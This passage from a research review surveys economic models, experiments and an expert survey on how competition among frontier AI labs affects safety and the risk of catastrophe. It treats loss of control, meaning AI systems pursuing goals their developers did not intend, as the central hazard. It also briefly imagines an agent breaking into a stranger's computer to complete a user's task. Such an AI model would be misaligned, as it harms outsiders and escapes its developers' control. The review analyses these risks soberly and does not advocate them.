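The third model, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), quantifies the race. It covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of N labs has its own computing power and chooses what share to use for capability research, which makes its models stronger. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. The more computing power a lab uses for capability research, the sooner it completes the takeoff period.

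The danger grows as models become more capable. Some of it comes from each month a model is used at a given capability level, and some from each step up to a new level. Safety researchers learn more over time, which reduces both. A lab that slows down therefore reaches each level with more safety knowledge but spends longer exposed to the danger. Gan measures the net benefit of delay as the value of a month, V. V is how much one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard, the total danger over the whole period.

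V can be zero or negative. The case for slowing down in this model depends on researchers learning useful things about safety in the time they gain. Without that progress, delay would only prolong the exposure, and labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab. If no catastrophe occurs, every lab keeps a business worth B, and one lab also wins a prize worth Π. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning by e^κ, where κ measures how decisive a head start is.

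Now suppose that the labs are level and one of them considers arriving a month earlier. It weighs up these effects, each as a fraction of what it stands to win:

- It gets its money a month sooner, which is worth r, the monthly discount rate.
- Its chance of the prize rises from 1/N by κ(N − 1)/N². Multiplying this by Π and dividing by the lab's expected total of Π/N + B gives κπ(N − 1)/N. Here π stands for Π/(Π + NB), the prize's share of the whole industry's value.
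- Its chance of losing everything also rises. One lab produces one Nth of the industry's hazard, so its own month of hurry adds only V/N.

The lab keeps speeding up until the cost equals the gains, which happens when V/N = r + κπ(N − 1)/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the month would reduce the cumulative hazard by at least this much. If the labs instead chose one speed for everyone, their hurdle would be just r, because no lab would gain on another and they would take the whole hazard into account.

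Gan's main example has three labs, with r at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and π at one half. The racing hurdle is about 8.3% a month, 33 times as high as the hurdle under a common rule. Ordinary impatience accounts for 0.25 points of it. The hazard externality adds (N − 1)r, or 0.5 points, because each lab ignores how its speed affects the other two. The remaining 7.5 points come from κ(N − 1)π, the reward for taking the prize from a rival. This reward is large because a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5 and the prize is half of the industry's value.

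The hazard externality matters more than the 0.5 points suggest, because it also strengthens the contest. A lab that counts only a third of the danger has three times as much reason to compete for the prize. Gan tests this by removing one force at a time. With both in place, labs spend 50% of their computing power on capability research and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If speed no longer helps to win the prize, research falls to 0.33% and the risk to 12%. If speed still helps but each lab counts all the danger from its own research, research falls to 3.1% and the risk to 33%. Averaged over the two orders in which the forces can be removed, the contest explains about 65% of the avoidable risk.

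"All the danger" here means only the danger to the labs. Gan leaves out the losses everyone else would suffer in a catastrophe and what customers gain from better AI. The common rule is therefore the one the labs would jointly prefer, which may not be best for the public.

### Risk with two, three, four and five labs

Adding a lab raises the hurdle in two ways. Each lab bears a smaller part of the danger it creates, and there is another rival to take the prize from. Gan's results, with Π worth three times B, are:

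| Number of labs | Racing hurdle (% a month) | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number, with a common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 5 | 12.5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The risk stops rising at four labs only because they already spend everything except the 5% for safety on capability research. Setting N to 1 in the formula gives a hurdle of r, so a lone lab would behave as if it were under the common rule. Adding a second lab starts the race and raises the risk by 47 percentage points, while the third adds 22 and the fourth only 6. In this model, a government that cut the field from four labs to three would achieve little, and even a cut to two would leave a 53% chance of catastrophe.

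These are all incentive effects. Gan divides a given amount of hazard among the labs, so a new lab adds no danger if every lab's speed stays the same. In a variant, each lab instead brings a fixed amount of hazard, which restores the exposure effect. The hurdle then peaks at 8.3% a month with three labs and falls to about 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five, so each lab added beyond the third makes all of them slightly more careful. Total risk still rises from one lab to five, because the added exposure outweighs the added care. In this variant, Gan's figures for other research shares imply a 51% to 60% chance of catastrophe with two labs and 83% to 90% with five. Gan presents the rise as a result that depends on these particular numbers and might not hold for others.

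None of these percentages is a forecast. The 75% risk for three labs is an input taken, like the 18-month takeoff period, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose κ so that three labs would spend half of their computing power on research. The model calculates how the risk changes from that starting point. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, or the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no value of κ makes three labs settle at 50% research. That does not mean the race goes away, because a short takeoff with κ left unchanged makes labs race even harder.

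Gan also tries a starting risk of 25%. Three racing labs then have a 25% chance of catastrophe, compared with 3.8% under a common rule, a gap of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The racing hurdle is 1.7% a month, still about seven times the hurdle under the common rule. The contest now accounts for 44% of the avoidable risk on average, so the hazard externality becomes the larger cause.

Other features of the competition matter as much as the number of labs. If a head start were half as decisive, three labs would have a 49% chance of catastrophe, slightly lower than the 53% for two labs in the main example. Reducing the prize from half of the industry's value to a quarter has a similar effect, giving a risk of 48.7%. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk falls only to 53.6%, because racing labs respond by speeding up and put the entire remaining 75% into capability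 research. With a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord of September 2026, which covers audits but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

### When every lab publishes its findings at once

A large number of labs need not race. Gan considers the case where every lab publishes each capability finding immediately, so that all of them work from the same frontier. Extra research by one lab would then bring everyone's arrival forward equally, so no lab could improve its chance of winning the prize by moving faster. The extra research would also raise the danger for everyone by the same proportion as it brought forward everyone's profits, so each lab would weigh the full hazard against its own impatience. Both the contest and the hazard externality would disappear, and the hurdle would fall to r, the same as under a common rule.

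In Gan's model, ten labs that shared everything would be as slow as one, which is the clearest evidence in these models that the number of developers does not drive the danger. In practice, a lab that publishes with a few months' delay keeps a head start for those months and has a reason to hold back its best findings. Gan also leaves out that foreign rivals can read the findings. The result applies only when labs publish everything, so a lab that releases last year's model while keeping this year's secret is still racing.

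### What one developer can achieve by slowing down

If competition makes developers reckless, one of them might try to change this by slowing down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are fairly hopeful that this could work. According to UChicago Harris, rivals in their model respond to a believable promise of slower, safer work by slowing down too, which can leave every firm better off.

Gan's results are less encouraging. If one of three labs cuts its research from 50% to 0.06%, the level set by the common rule, the other two slow down only to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the labs would get if all three followed the rule. A joint promise to slow down would not hold without enforcement, because each lab would gain by secretly speeding up again.

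When one lab slows down, its rivals may speed up, and this is more likely when there are more labs. For small changes among labs that are level, Gan finds that the response depends on Π/B, the value of the prize divided by the value of each lab's ordinary business. Rivals also slow down if this ratio is greater than N(N − 2), where N is the number of labs, and speed up if it is smaller. With two labs the threshold is 0, so the rival always slows down. With four labs it is 8, so the rivals speed up unless the prize is worth more than eight times each lab's ordinary business.

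The same is true of Armstrong and colleagues' model. Suppose e = 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If the leader insists on complete safety and there is only one other team, that team can win with a safety level just below 0.7, and the risk falls to about 30%. Now add a third team 0.1 behind the second. The leader's caution leaves the race to two teams that are closer together, so the second team cuts its safety to 0.1 to keep the third from overtaking it, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

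### Assumptions common to the three models

All three models assume that safety work slows a developer down and that a catastrophe harms every developer, whichever one causes it. Their results depend heavily on the first assumption. If careful engineering also made systems work better, cutting corners would not reliably make a developer faster.

These models leave little room for competition to make developers more careful. In Gan's model, labs do not value income from customers, so customers cannot punish a careless lab by leaving. In both Gan's model and Armstrong and colleagues', the only possible failure is final, so developers cannot learn from smaller accidents. Each developer also chooses only once, so it cannot wait to see what a rival does or retaliate against one that breaks a truce. Models that allow waiting or retaliation can give different results.

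The models are good evidence that competition could make developers less careful, and they show under what conditions it would. They do not measure how strong the effect is among real companies, because none of their main inputs comes from observing how developers behave.

The three models also deal almost entirely with loss of control. Gan explicitly interprets the danger as AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model the disaster comes from the winner's own system. No player in any of the models tries to steal anything, but theft could still affect the race by changing the lead. If the second team in Armstrong and colleagues' model stole the leader's weights and drew level, the lead Δ would fall to zero, and so would the amount of safety the leader could maintain without falling behind.

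## Models in which competition makes developers wait or hold back

Competition could make developers more cautious if they can watch and respond to each other. A developer can let a rival release a risky product first and see what happens, or slow down as long as the rival does too. The models that explore these possibilities cover unsafe AI systems but not weight theft.

### Waiting to see what happens to a rival

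*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that must decide when to release an AI product. Each product has the same chance of being unsafe. A firm can release its product in the first period, and everyone then learns whether it is safe. It can instead spend that period testing the product privately and release it in the second period if it finds no problem.

A safe product earns 1 per period if it has the whole market. If a product is unsafe, its maker loses L and then withdraws it. Firms that release together split profits and losses equally. If one firm releases a safe product first and the other follows, the first keeps more than half of the market.

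In an invented example, each product has a 40% chance of being unsafe, L is 1.8, tests never miss a problem, and the first firm keeps 75% of the market. Releasing an untested product loses 0.12 on average in the first period (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1.8), so two firms that decided together would both test first. The table uses the paper's formulas to show one firm's expected profit over both periods when the firms decide separately.

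| How the two products' flaws are related | Both wait | It releases early, rival waits | It waits, rival releases early | Both release early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Independent | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

If the flaws are identical, each firm does better by releasing early, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release early and earn 0.24 instead of the 0.30 they would earn if both waited, which Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom. If the flaws are independent, neither firm gains by releasing first, so both can wait. But a firm that expects its rival to release early will do so too, so the fear of missing out can still start a race.

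Firms hurry more when their products are similar, because similar products are more likely to both turn out safe. If both are safe, the firms later have to share the market, which makes a head start worth more. When the products are unrelated, a firm whose product is safe is more likely to have the market to itself without hurrying. Shared flaws would lower the chance of at least one failure if firms took the same care, but in this model they also make firms less careful.

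Competition can instead make a firm wait when tests are imperfect, because a rival's experience may reveal a danger that the firm's own tests missed. Suppose both firms' products have the same flaws, tests catch 80% of unsafe products and the first firm to release keeps only 55% of the market. If its rival releases early, a firm does better by waiting (0.27) than by also releasing early (0.24). If its rival waits, it does better by releasing early (0.21) than by waiting (0.17). One firm therefore releases early and the other waits to learn from the result. If the chance of an unsafe product rises to 44%, neither releases early, although an early release would raise their joint profit from 0.27 to 0.33.

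Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, but they mean only that there is too little entry to maximize the firms' joint profits. They find that when an unsafe product would do great harm to society, the public is usually best off if neither firm releases early. The public gains much less if only one firm holds back, because the other then serves the whole market. If both products would have the same flaws, that firm's product alone does as much harm as the two would together.

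Firms can learn from a rival's failure only if the failure is survivable. The model also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product and prevent further harm. If it can't, rivals learn of the danger too late for the information to be useful. They also learn nothing from a loss of control inside a laboratory unless they hear about it. The model has only two firms, so it does not show whether adding more would make waiting more common.

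### Stopping because a rival will stop too

In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take this as a sign that developers would like to slow down, but only if their competitors do too. They ask when developers could do this without a binding agreement.

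In one model, two firms advance at the same speed until they choose to stop, and stopping is permanent. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and its chance per unit of time, called the hazard rate, depends on the more advanced firm's technology. The danger disappears once both firms stop, because development causes it.

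If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither will go beyond a certain point. At that point, if one firm has stopped, the other's gain from going further no longer justifies the risk. Either firm can therefore stop there, knowing that its rival will see this and prefer to stop too.

The point at which two competing firms stop can be very dangerous. Suppose the hazard rate starts at 0.2 and grows by a factor of e^0.4, or about 1.5, per unit of time. Better technology increases a firm's profit at a rate of 0.3, and taking customers from an equally advanced rival adds 0.5. The two firms then stop when the hazard rate reaches 0.8, by which time there is a 78% chance that disaster has already struck. A monopolist would stop at 0.3, when that chance is 22%. Shared danger limits the race in this model, but two firms never stop earlier than a monopolist would, so competition is no safer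 than monopoly.

Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument for a stopping point also works with more than two firms, but they do not calculate how adding firms changes that point. If all the firms are level, their formula for market shares extends easily. The gain from taking customers is 0.5 with two firms, 0.67 with three and 0.9 with ten. The chance of disaster before the stopping point is then 85% with three firms and 92% with ten. Firms may still hold back, but they do so later. As in Gan's model, most of the extra danger comes from adding the second firm.

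If each firm is slow enough to notice that its rival has stopped, it can be rational for both to continue forever, which makes disaster certain. This is because a firm that stops first falls behind and remains exposed to the disaster until its rival notices and stops too. Faster detection rules out continuing forever, but each firm would still rather stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped, so they may go somewhat past the safe stopping point.

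In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the outcome also depends on trust, because each firm thinks its rival might be a "crazy type" that never stops. When trust is low, rational firms always race until disaster strikes. When it is high, they will probably stop. At intermediate levels of trust, either can happen, and somewhat faster monitoring can do harm by reducing what a firm loses by waiting for the other to stop first.

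More firms would probably make it harder for each firm to trust its rivals to stop, although the model does not cover this. If each rival has an independent 10% chance of never stopping, the chance that a firm's restraint is futile is 10% with one rival, 27% with three and 61% with nine.

### Pacing, retaliation and hidden models

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms speed up, slow down or pause at any time, because a firm that has stopped permanently cannot punish a rival for breaking a truce. Safety knowledge improves at a constant speed g, below the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. Firms that start at that level can "pace", advancing only as fast as safety improves, or race at full speed.

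A firm's profit grows by α for each unit of its own progress and shrinks by β for each unit of its rival's. Each firm progresses at rate 1 if it races and g if it paces, so profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) when both race than when both pace. If the hazard from racing is lower than this, both firms do better by racing, and they cannot sustain pacing permanently. If the hazard is higher, both prefer pacing, and each can deter the other from speeding up by threatening to race in response.

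Restraint is still not guaranteed. A firm that expects its rival to race regardless may race too, because slowing down alone means losing its position. All-out racing remains stable until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, firms race if the hazard is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, they may race or pace, depending on what they expect of each other. Above 1, pacing is stable but all-out racing is not.

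Greater danger thus encourages restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* firms race under a wider range of conditions when the catastrophe would be worse. The results differ because a firm that paces in Fudenberg and Koh's model can avoid the catastrophe, since its rival also has a reason to pace. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, Roussel and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that when countries are racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), a moratorium would be in a country's own interest under certain conditions.

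Pacing has to start early. If the leading firm has already advanced far beyond what anyone knows how to make safe, it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so it keeps racing despite the danger.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If rivals see a model only when its developer releases it, some time after building it, a firm can cheat for that long before anyone responds, and keep the lead it gains. Suppose α, β and g have the same values as before, the discount rate is 3, and the hazard is constant whenever capability is beyond what safety knowledge can handle. If the hazard is 0.6, firms can keep pacing only if the delay is at most 0.09 units of time. If the hazard is 0.9, the maximum delay is 0.61. If the hazard is 1 or more, firms can keep pacing however long the delay.

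Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in outside evaluators who work inside companies and report on unreleased models. Their example is METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Their analysis leaves out the possibility that more openness about which company has the best unreleased model might also help a thief choose a target.

Neither paper shows that restraint gets harder as firms are added, because the worked-out results in both are for two firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that adding a cautious public developer can improve welfare in some circumstances. Bueno de Mesquita also told UChicago Harris that private firms may support regulation because common limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

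### When safe conduct wins in a long race

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model firms that race through many rounds and tend to copy whichever strategy has earned the most. Unsafe firms move faster and avoid the cost of safety, but they may suffer a disaster that wipes out their earnings. If they are found out, they also earn nothing in that round. "Conditional" firms start out safe but switch to unsafe conduct if any firm was unsafe in the previous round.

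In a short race, the final prize matters much more than the income from each round, so success depends almost entirely on speed. In a long race, that income matters more, and teams can gain by staying safe. The table shows how high an unsafe team's chance of disaster must be before safe or conditional teams are more likely to displace unsafe teams than to be displaced by them. The figures come from the paper's formulas and assume that unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and that the income per round is six times the cost of safety.

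| Type of race | 2 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Short race | 78% | 94% |
| Long race, always-safe teams, no detection | 48% | 99% |
| Long race, conditional teams, no detection | 17% | 17% |
| Long race, always-safe teams, 50% chance of detection per round | Any risk | Any risk |

In a short race, adding teams makes it more likely that an unsafe team wins. In a long race without detection, always-safe teams do worse as more teams join, because each pays the full cost of safety out of a smaller share of the income. Conditional teams avoid this because they fall behind for only one round. If there is some chance of detection, though, adding teams raises the conditional teams' threshold.

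Conditional teams keep a race safe only once the unsafe teams have disappeared, because a single unsafe team makes all the conditional teams around it unsafe. That condition is hard to meet among three or four frontier developers, who cannot wait for generations of imitation to eliminate a reckless one.

Han and colleagues also conclude that in some long races, governments should encourage more risk-taking. But they measure welfare as the average payoff to the teams, which leaves out harm to anyone else.

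### The market-discipline argument

Even if its rivals did not restrain a developer, the fear of losing customers, investors, insurers and staff might. This is the rival claim that competition disciplines developers, and it needs all of these premises:

1. Customers, investors, insurers and staff can tell which developers are careless.
2. They care about the harm that a careless developer would cause.
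3. They can switch to a safer developer that is nearly as good.
4. A developer loses more when they leave than it gains by hurrying.
5. After a failure, there is still a market in which to punish the developer.

Competition matters here mainly because it lets customers switch developers. A second developer makes a large difference to a monopolist's customers, who have nowhere else to go, but a tenth adds little if customers already have several good choices. So even if the argument succeeds, it supports having a few developers more than having many. Switching may also be hard. Choi and colleagues point out that AI agents learn their users' habits, so customers who change supplier lose that personalisation. This gives early developers an advantage, which encourages developers to rush, and makes it harder for customers to punish careless ones.

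Before an accident, outsiders cannot easily tell which developers are careless, because they see little of how companies test unreleased systems. A visible accident makes this easier, but a company that hides its near misses may look safer than one that reports them.

The argument is weakest where harm falls on outsiders. A customer has good reason to leave if an agent deletes their files, but may have got what they wanted if it breaks into a stranger's computer to finish their task. Choi and colleagues' model illustrates how large this hazard externality can be. Suppose a safe product is worth 1 to the firm and 1 to consumers, while an unsafe one causes a loss of 1.8 to the firm and 18 to society as a whole. Without tests or a second period, a lone firm releases the product if the chance that it is unsafe is below 36%, but release benefits society only if that chance is below 10%. For the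 firm to apply the 10% threshold, customers and others would have to raise its own loss from an unsafe product fivefold, to 9.

Insurers and investors can't easily supply that pressure. Insurance premiums reflect outsiders' losses only if the law makes the developer liable for them, and investors can lose no more than they put in, however great the damage. Many staff, however, would object to harming strangers even if the company never had to pay. Rival employers make it easier for them to resign, but if the most worried people leave, those who remain may be less likely to object.

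The loss of customers must also outweigh the gain from speed. In Han and colleagues' model, unsafe teams that are found out lose their income for the round, which is a simple form of market discipline. This works well in a long race, but in a short one the chance of detection doesn't affect whether safe conduct wins, because the income at stake is tiny compared with the prize. Punishing teams for many rounds doesn't change this.

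Competition also can't penalize carelessness if the resulting catastrophe destroys the market, because a careful firm then loses as much as a careless one. Han and colleagues find the same weakness in long races. In their two-team example without detection, the risk needed for conditional teams to win rises from 17% to 33% if a disaster also wipes out the earnings of the unsafe team's rival.

Market discipline is therefore most plausible for small, visible failures that hurt a developer's own customers. It may also improve security against weight theft, if someone notices the theft. It offers much less protection against an irreversible loss of control.

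### Assumptions that decide the direction

Whether rivalry makes developers hastier or more careful depends on a few assumptions:

| Assumption | Rivalry encourages haste if | Rivalry leaves room for caution if |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for being first | A short lead wins a large, lasting prize | Income comes steadily and later entrants can catch up, or developers share findings at once, as in one of Gan's cases |
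| What rivals can see | Developers hide their progress for a long time | Developers quickly notice when a rival speeds up or stops |
| How rivals respond | Each expects the others to race whatever it does | Each expects the others to slow down if it does |
| Nature of a failure | It is final, or the developer bears little of the loss | Rivals can learn from it and customers can punish it |

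## Experiments on simulated races and surveys of experts

The race models assume that competitors respond to rivals and risks in particular ways. Researchers can test that assumption by having paid participants or AI systems play a race with similar rules. These experiments record actual choices, but in a setting far removed from an AI company. Researchers can also survey experts about how dangerous they expect competition between real companies to be, though the answers are opinions.

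### A race between two people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people to run imaginary companies in a technology race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, who came from 172 pairs.

In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved the player's company forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. The unsafe choice also earned more points in that round, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival chose safe development and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose unsafe development. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, which gives an average of nine. The player whose company had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, or split them with the rival if they tied.

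At the end of the race, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from it. The chance of a setback was the player's share of unsafe rounds multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a player who chose unsafe development in half of the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback. A player who lost the race kept their earnings regardless of how often they had chosen unsafe development.

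The table shows one player's average earnings in points, calculated from these rules for a race of nine rounds.

| How the two players behave | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Player unsafe once, rival always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Player always unsafe, rival always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

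If one player makes a single unsafe choice while the other stays safe, that choice breaks the tie and wins the whole prize, so it pays well even at the highest risk. The experiment therefore represents a race in which a tiny lead is decisive, and most of the models predict haste under that condition. When the maximum risk is 10%, two reckless players earn slightly more than two careful ones.

### Copying a rival and falling behind

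Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would choose unsafe development less often with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%. But from the second round on, both groups chose it 56% of the time. The researchers then added the 10% group, which chose it 64% of the time. That difference is about a third of a standard deviation and is barely statistically significant by the usual test. (One caption in the paper has the direction reversed, but the averages and the regressions both show more unsafe choices at 10%.) Contrary to another prediction, players who preferred riskier gambles in a separate task were no more likely to choose unsafe development.

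The paper's main findings come from patterns the researchers looked for after these predictions failed. Such patterns are more likely to be flukes than results predicted in advance are, so they need confirmation from a new experiment.

The clearest pattern is that players copied their rivals. In the simpler regressions, the odds that a player chose unsafe development were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. For a player who would otherwise choose it half of the time, that means choosing it about 70% of the time. These players resemble the "conditional" firms in Han and colleagues' model, which abandon safety when a rival does.

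Some of this link may run the other way. If a player is unsafe throughout and the rival copies them, the rival's last choice will predict the player's next one even though the player is not reacting to the rival. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their estimates do not establish cause and effect. They also ran the type of regression they had registered in advance, which lets the general level of unsafe play differ between pairs. Its coefficient for the rival's previous choice was less than half as large as in the comparable main regression and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

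The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players were safe, each step a player was ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter in one regression (p = 0.048). In another, which left out the player's first choice of the game, the effect was slightly smaller and not significant (p = 0.113). After a round in which the player had been unsafe and the rival safe, the estimates point the other way, with players further ahead more likely to be unsafe again. When the researchers averaged over all these situations, being ahead made no clear difference.

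The game's rules could also explain part of the pattern, even if players had no fear of falling behind. Only a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback, so someone who is certain to lose earns 1.4 extra points from every unsafe round at no risk, while the leader could lose the whole prize. In a real race, however, a company in third place can also lose control of a system.

On average, winners had chosen unsafe development more often than losers, which is unsurprising since unsafe choices were faster. A careless competitor can therefore take the lead in a race even if racing doesn't make anyone more careless.

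### Could more rivals change the result?

Every player in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment faced exactly one rival, so it cannot show whether three competitors are more reckless than two. It also cannot show whether two are more reckless than one, because no one developed the technology alone. It does provide evidence about how people respond to a rival's conduct, and weaker evidence about how they respond to the size of the lead.

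If players copy their rivals, the number of rivals might affect how often they act unsafely, but the direction of the effect depends on whom they copy. Suppose each rival is unsafe in 20% of rounds, independently of the others. With one rival, a player who copies unsafe behavior would do so in 20% of rounds. With four, a player who copies any unsafe rival would do so in 59% of rounds, while one who copies only a majority would do so in 3%. A two-player game can't show which rule is closer to how people behave.

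Careless players tend to win, which suggests more clearly that having more players increases the danger. Suppose the least careful player wins, and each player's share of unsafe rounds is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, however many rivals they have. The winner's share then averages 67% with two players and 83% with five. The effect would be smaller in a real race, where skill and computing power also determine who wins.

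Older laboratory contests give some indirect support. Fernández Domingos and Han report that people in tournaments often take more risks when their chance of winning is low or when the winner takes most of the reward. Adding equally matched contestants lowers each one's chance of winning, so it could also encourage risk-taking. But the risks in those contests were gambles on the player's own performance, not accidents that a player could prevent by working more slowly.

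### The same race with AI agents

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, did vary the number of players, having AI language models play the same race in groups of two to five. They used seven models in all. In each round, an agent saw the state of the race and the previous round's choices, then picked safe or unsafe development without seeing the others' choices for that round.

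The rules give agents in larger groups more reason to edge ahead. The prize is 100 points regardless of group size, so five careful players who tie get 20 each, while two get 50 each. The group also shares a fixed income each round, and a safe choice costs 1 point, so five players who all choose safe development lose a little money every round. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, a single unsafe choice against safe rivals raises a player's average earnings from 59 to 103 points with two players, and from 18 to 93 with five.

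Pham and colleagues found no steady rise or fall in unsafe play as the groups grew, although it should have become more common if the agents had simply followed these incentives. The pattern in groups of three to five depended on the model. The link between an agent's rank in the race and its choices also changed with its assigned personality. For example, the researchers told some agents that their company's executive believed rivals do better through mutual restraint.

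This is weak evidence against the idea that adding competitors has one predictable effect. Pham and colleagues call their results exploratory and do not claim to have measured the effect of adding a player. When they tested whether the agents understood the game, models that could repeat the rules correctly often lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated their expected earnings. The models sometimes made different choices when the researchers supplied correct arithmetic or changed the format of the answers, although the rules were the same. An agent that cannot work out what it stands to gain may not respond to a stronger incentive that a company's managers would notice at once.

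The two experiments are also not independent. Fernández Domingos and Han both helped write the AI study, which reuses their game, and Han led the earlier work on the model that supplies its rules for larger groups. If the basic design misrepresents how AI companies compete, both studies have that flaw.

### Two-pound disasters

Participants in the human experiment had little to lose. The prize was worth £2, and a participant's total bonus for about 20 minutes could not exceed £5. People may take risks with £2 that they would not take with a company. But company managers may face pressures that participants did not, such as investors expecting growth or staff leaving for a rival. The experiment could therefore overstate or understate the risks that real developers would take.

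A more serious problem is that, in both experiments, a setback hurt only the player whose choices had caused it. Their design therefore left out the hazard externality, which accounts for a large part of the danger in Gan's model. Participants might have been more careful if a setback had also cost their rival money, or less careful because the loss was shared. A better test would randomly assign people to races with one, two, three or five companies and let one company's disaster wipe out everyone's earnings.

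Neither game lets players steal a rival's progress or spend anything to protect their own, so the experiments are relevant to loss of control but not to weight theft.

### What 272 experts expected

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts between September and November 2025 about 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and read each other's anonymous answers and reasons in between. Experts rated a risk's severity only if they claimed expertise in it, and 68 did so for "competitive dynamics".

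The experts were given a definition that covers AI developers or "state-like actors" that race for strategic or economic advantage, "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". Accepting this definition meant accepting that racing makes unsafe releases more likely, so the survey measures how bad experts expect the consequences to be and is not evidence that competition causes carelessness. The definition also combines companies with countries and does not mention the number of competitors.

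Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), for the five years to 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new protections, and once assuming they would add "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones. The table gives the panel's averages for the four risks with the highest severity.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new protections | 95% interval for that average | Chance with pragmatic protections |
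|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |

Saeri and colleagues list competitive dynamics second, but it is safer to treat it as one of a leading group, because the first three risks have the same score to two decimal places and their intervals overlap heavily. Competitive dynamics ranks lower on another question, which let all 272 experts name up to three of the 24 risks as their greatest concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, and competitive dynamics was not in the top five. People who study AI races may worry about them more than other AI experts do.

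The 16.6% refers to "catastrophic" outcomes, which included more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or a worldwide collapse of democracy, so it is not an estimate of the chance that a developer irreversibly loses control of a system. One expert attributed a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot partly to competition, because companies want to keep users engaged. The experts were therefore picturing very different harms when they gave their numbers.

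The experts also disagreed about how easily companies could escape the race. One thought market pressure would push firms to release products that they privately expected to do great harm, as had happened in the car and chemical industries. Another thought there were "very easy things industry can do", such as founding a jointly owned insurance company through which developers would police each other, but was less certain about rivalry between countries. The panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by more than half with pragmatic protections, which partly fits the more hopeful view. The survey did not specify those protections, so its results are not evidence that the experts had in mind a limit on the number of developers.

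Such a limit could also worsen power centralisation, another highly ranked risk. Saeri and colleagues define this as AI concentrating power and resources in certain groups, especially those that own powerful systems. The panel considered it about as severe as competitive dynamics and expected pragmatic protections to reduce it less. A government that left only two frontier developers might reduce the danger from competition but increase the danger from centralised power. The survey did not ask experts to compare these two outcomes.

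### How far to trust the panel

The panel was not a random sample of AI experts. Of the 826 direct invitations and referrals for which Saeri and colleagues could track replies, 163 (20%) led to a completed survey. Other participants volunteered through a public form. People who worry about AI risks are probably more willing to complete a survey about them. Saeri and colleagues also note that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do.

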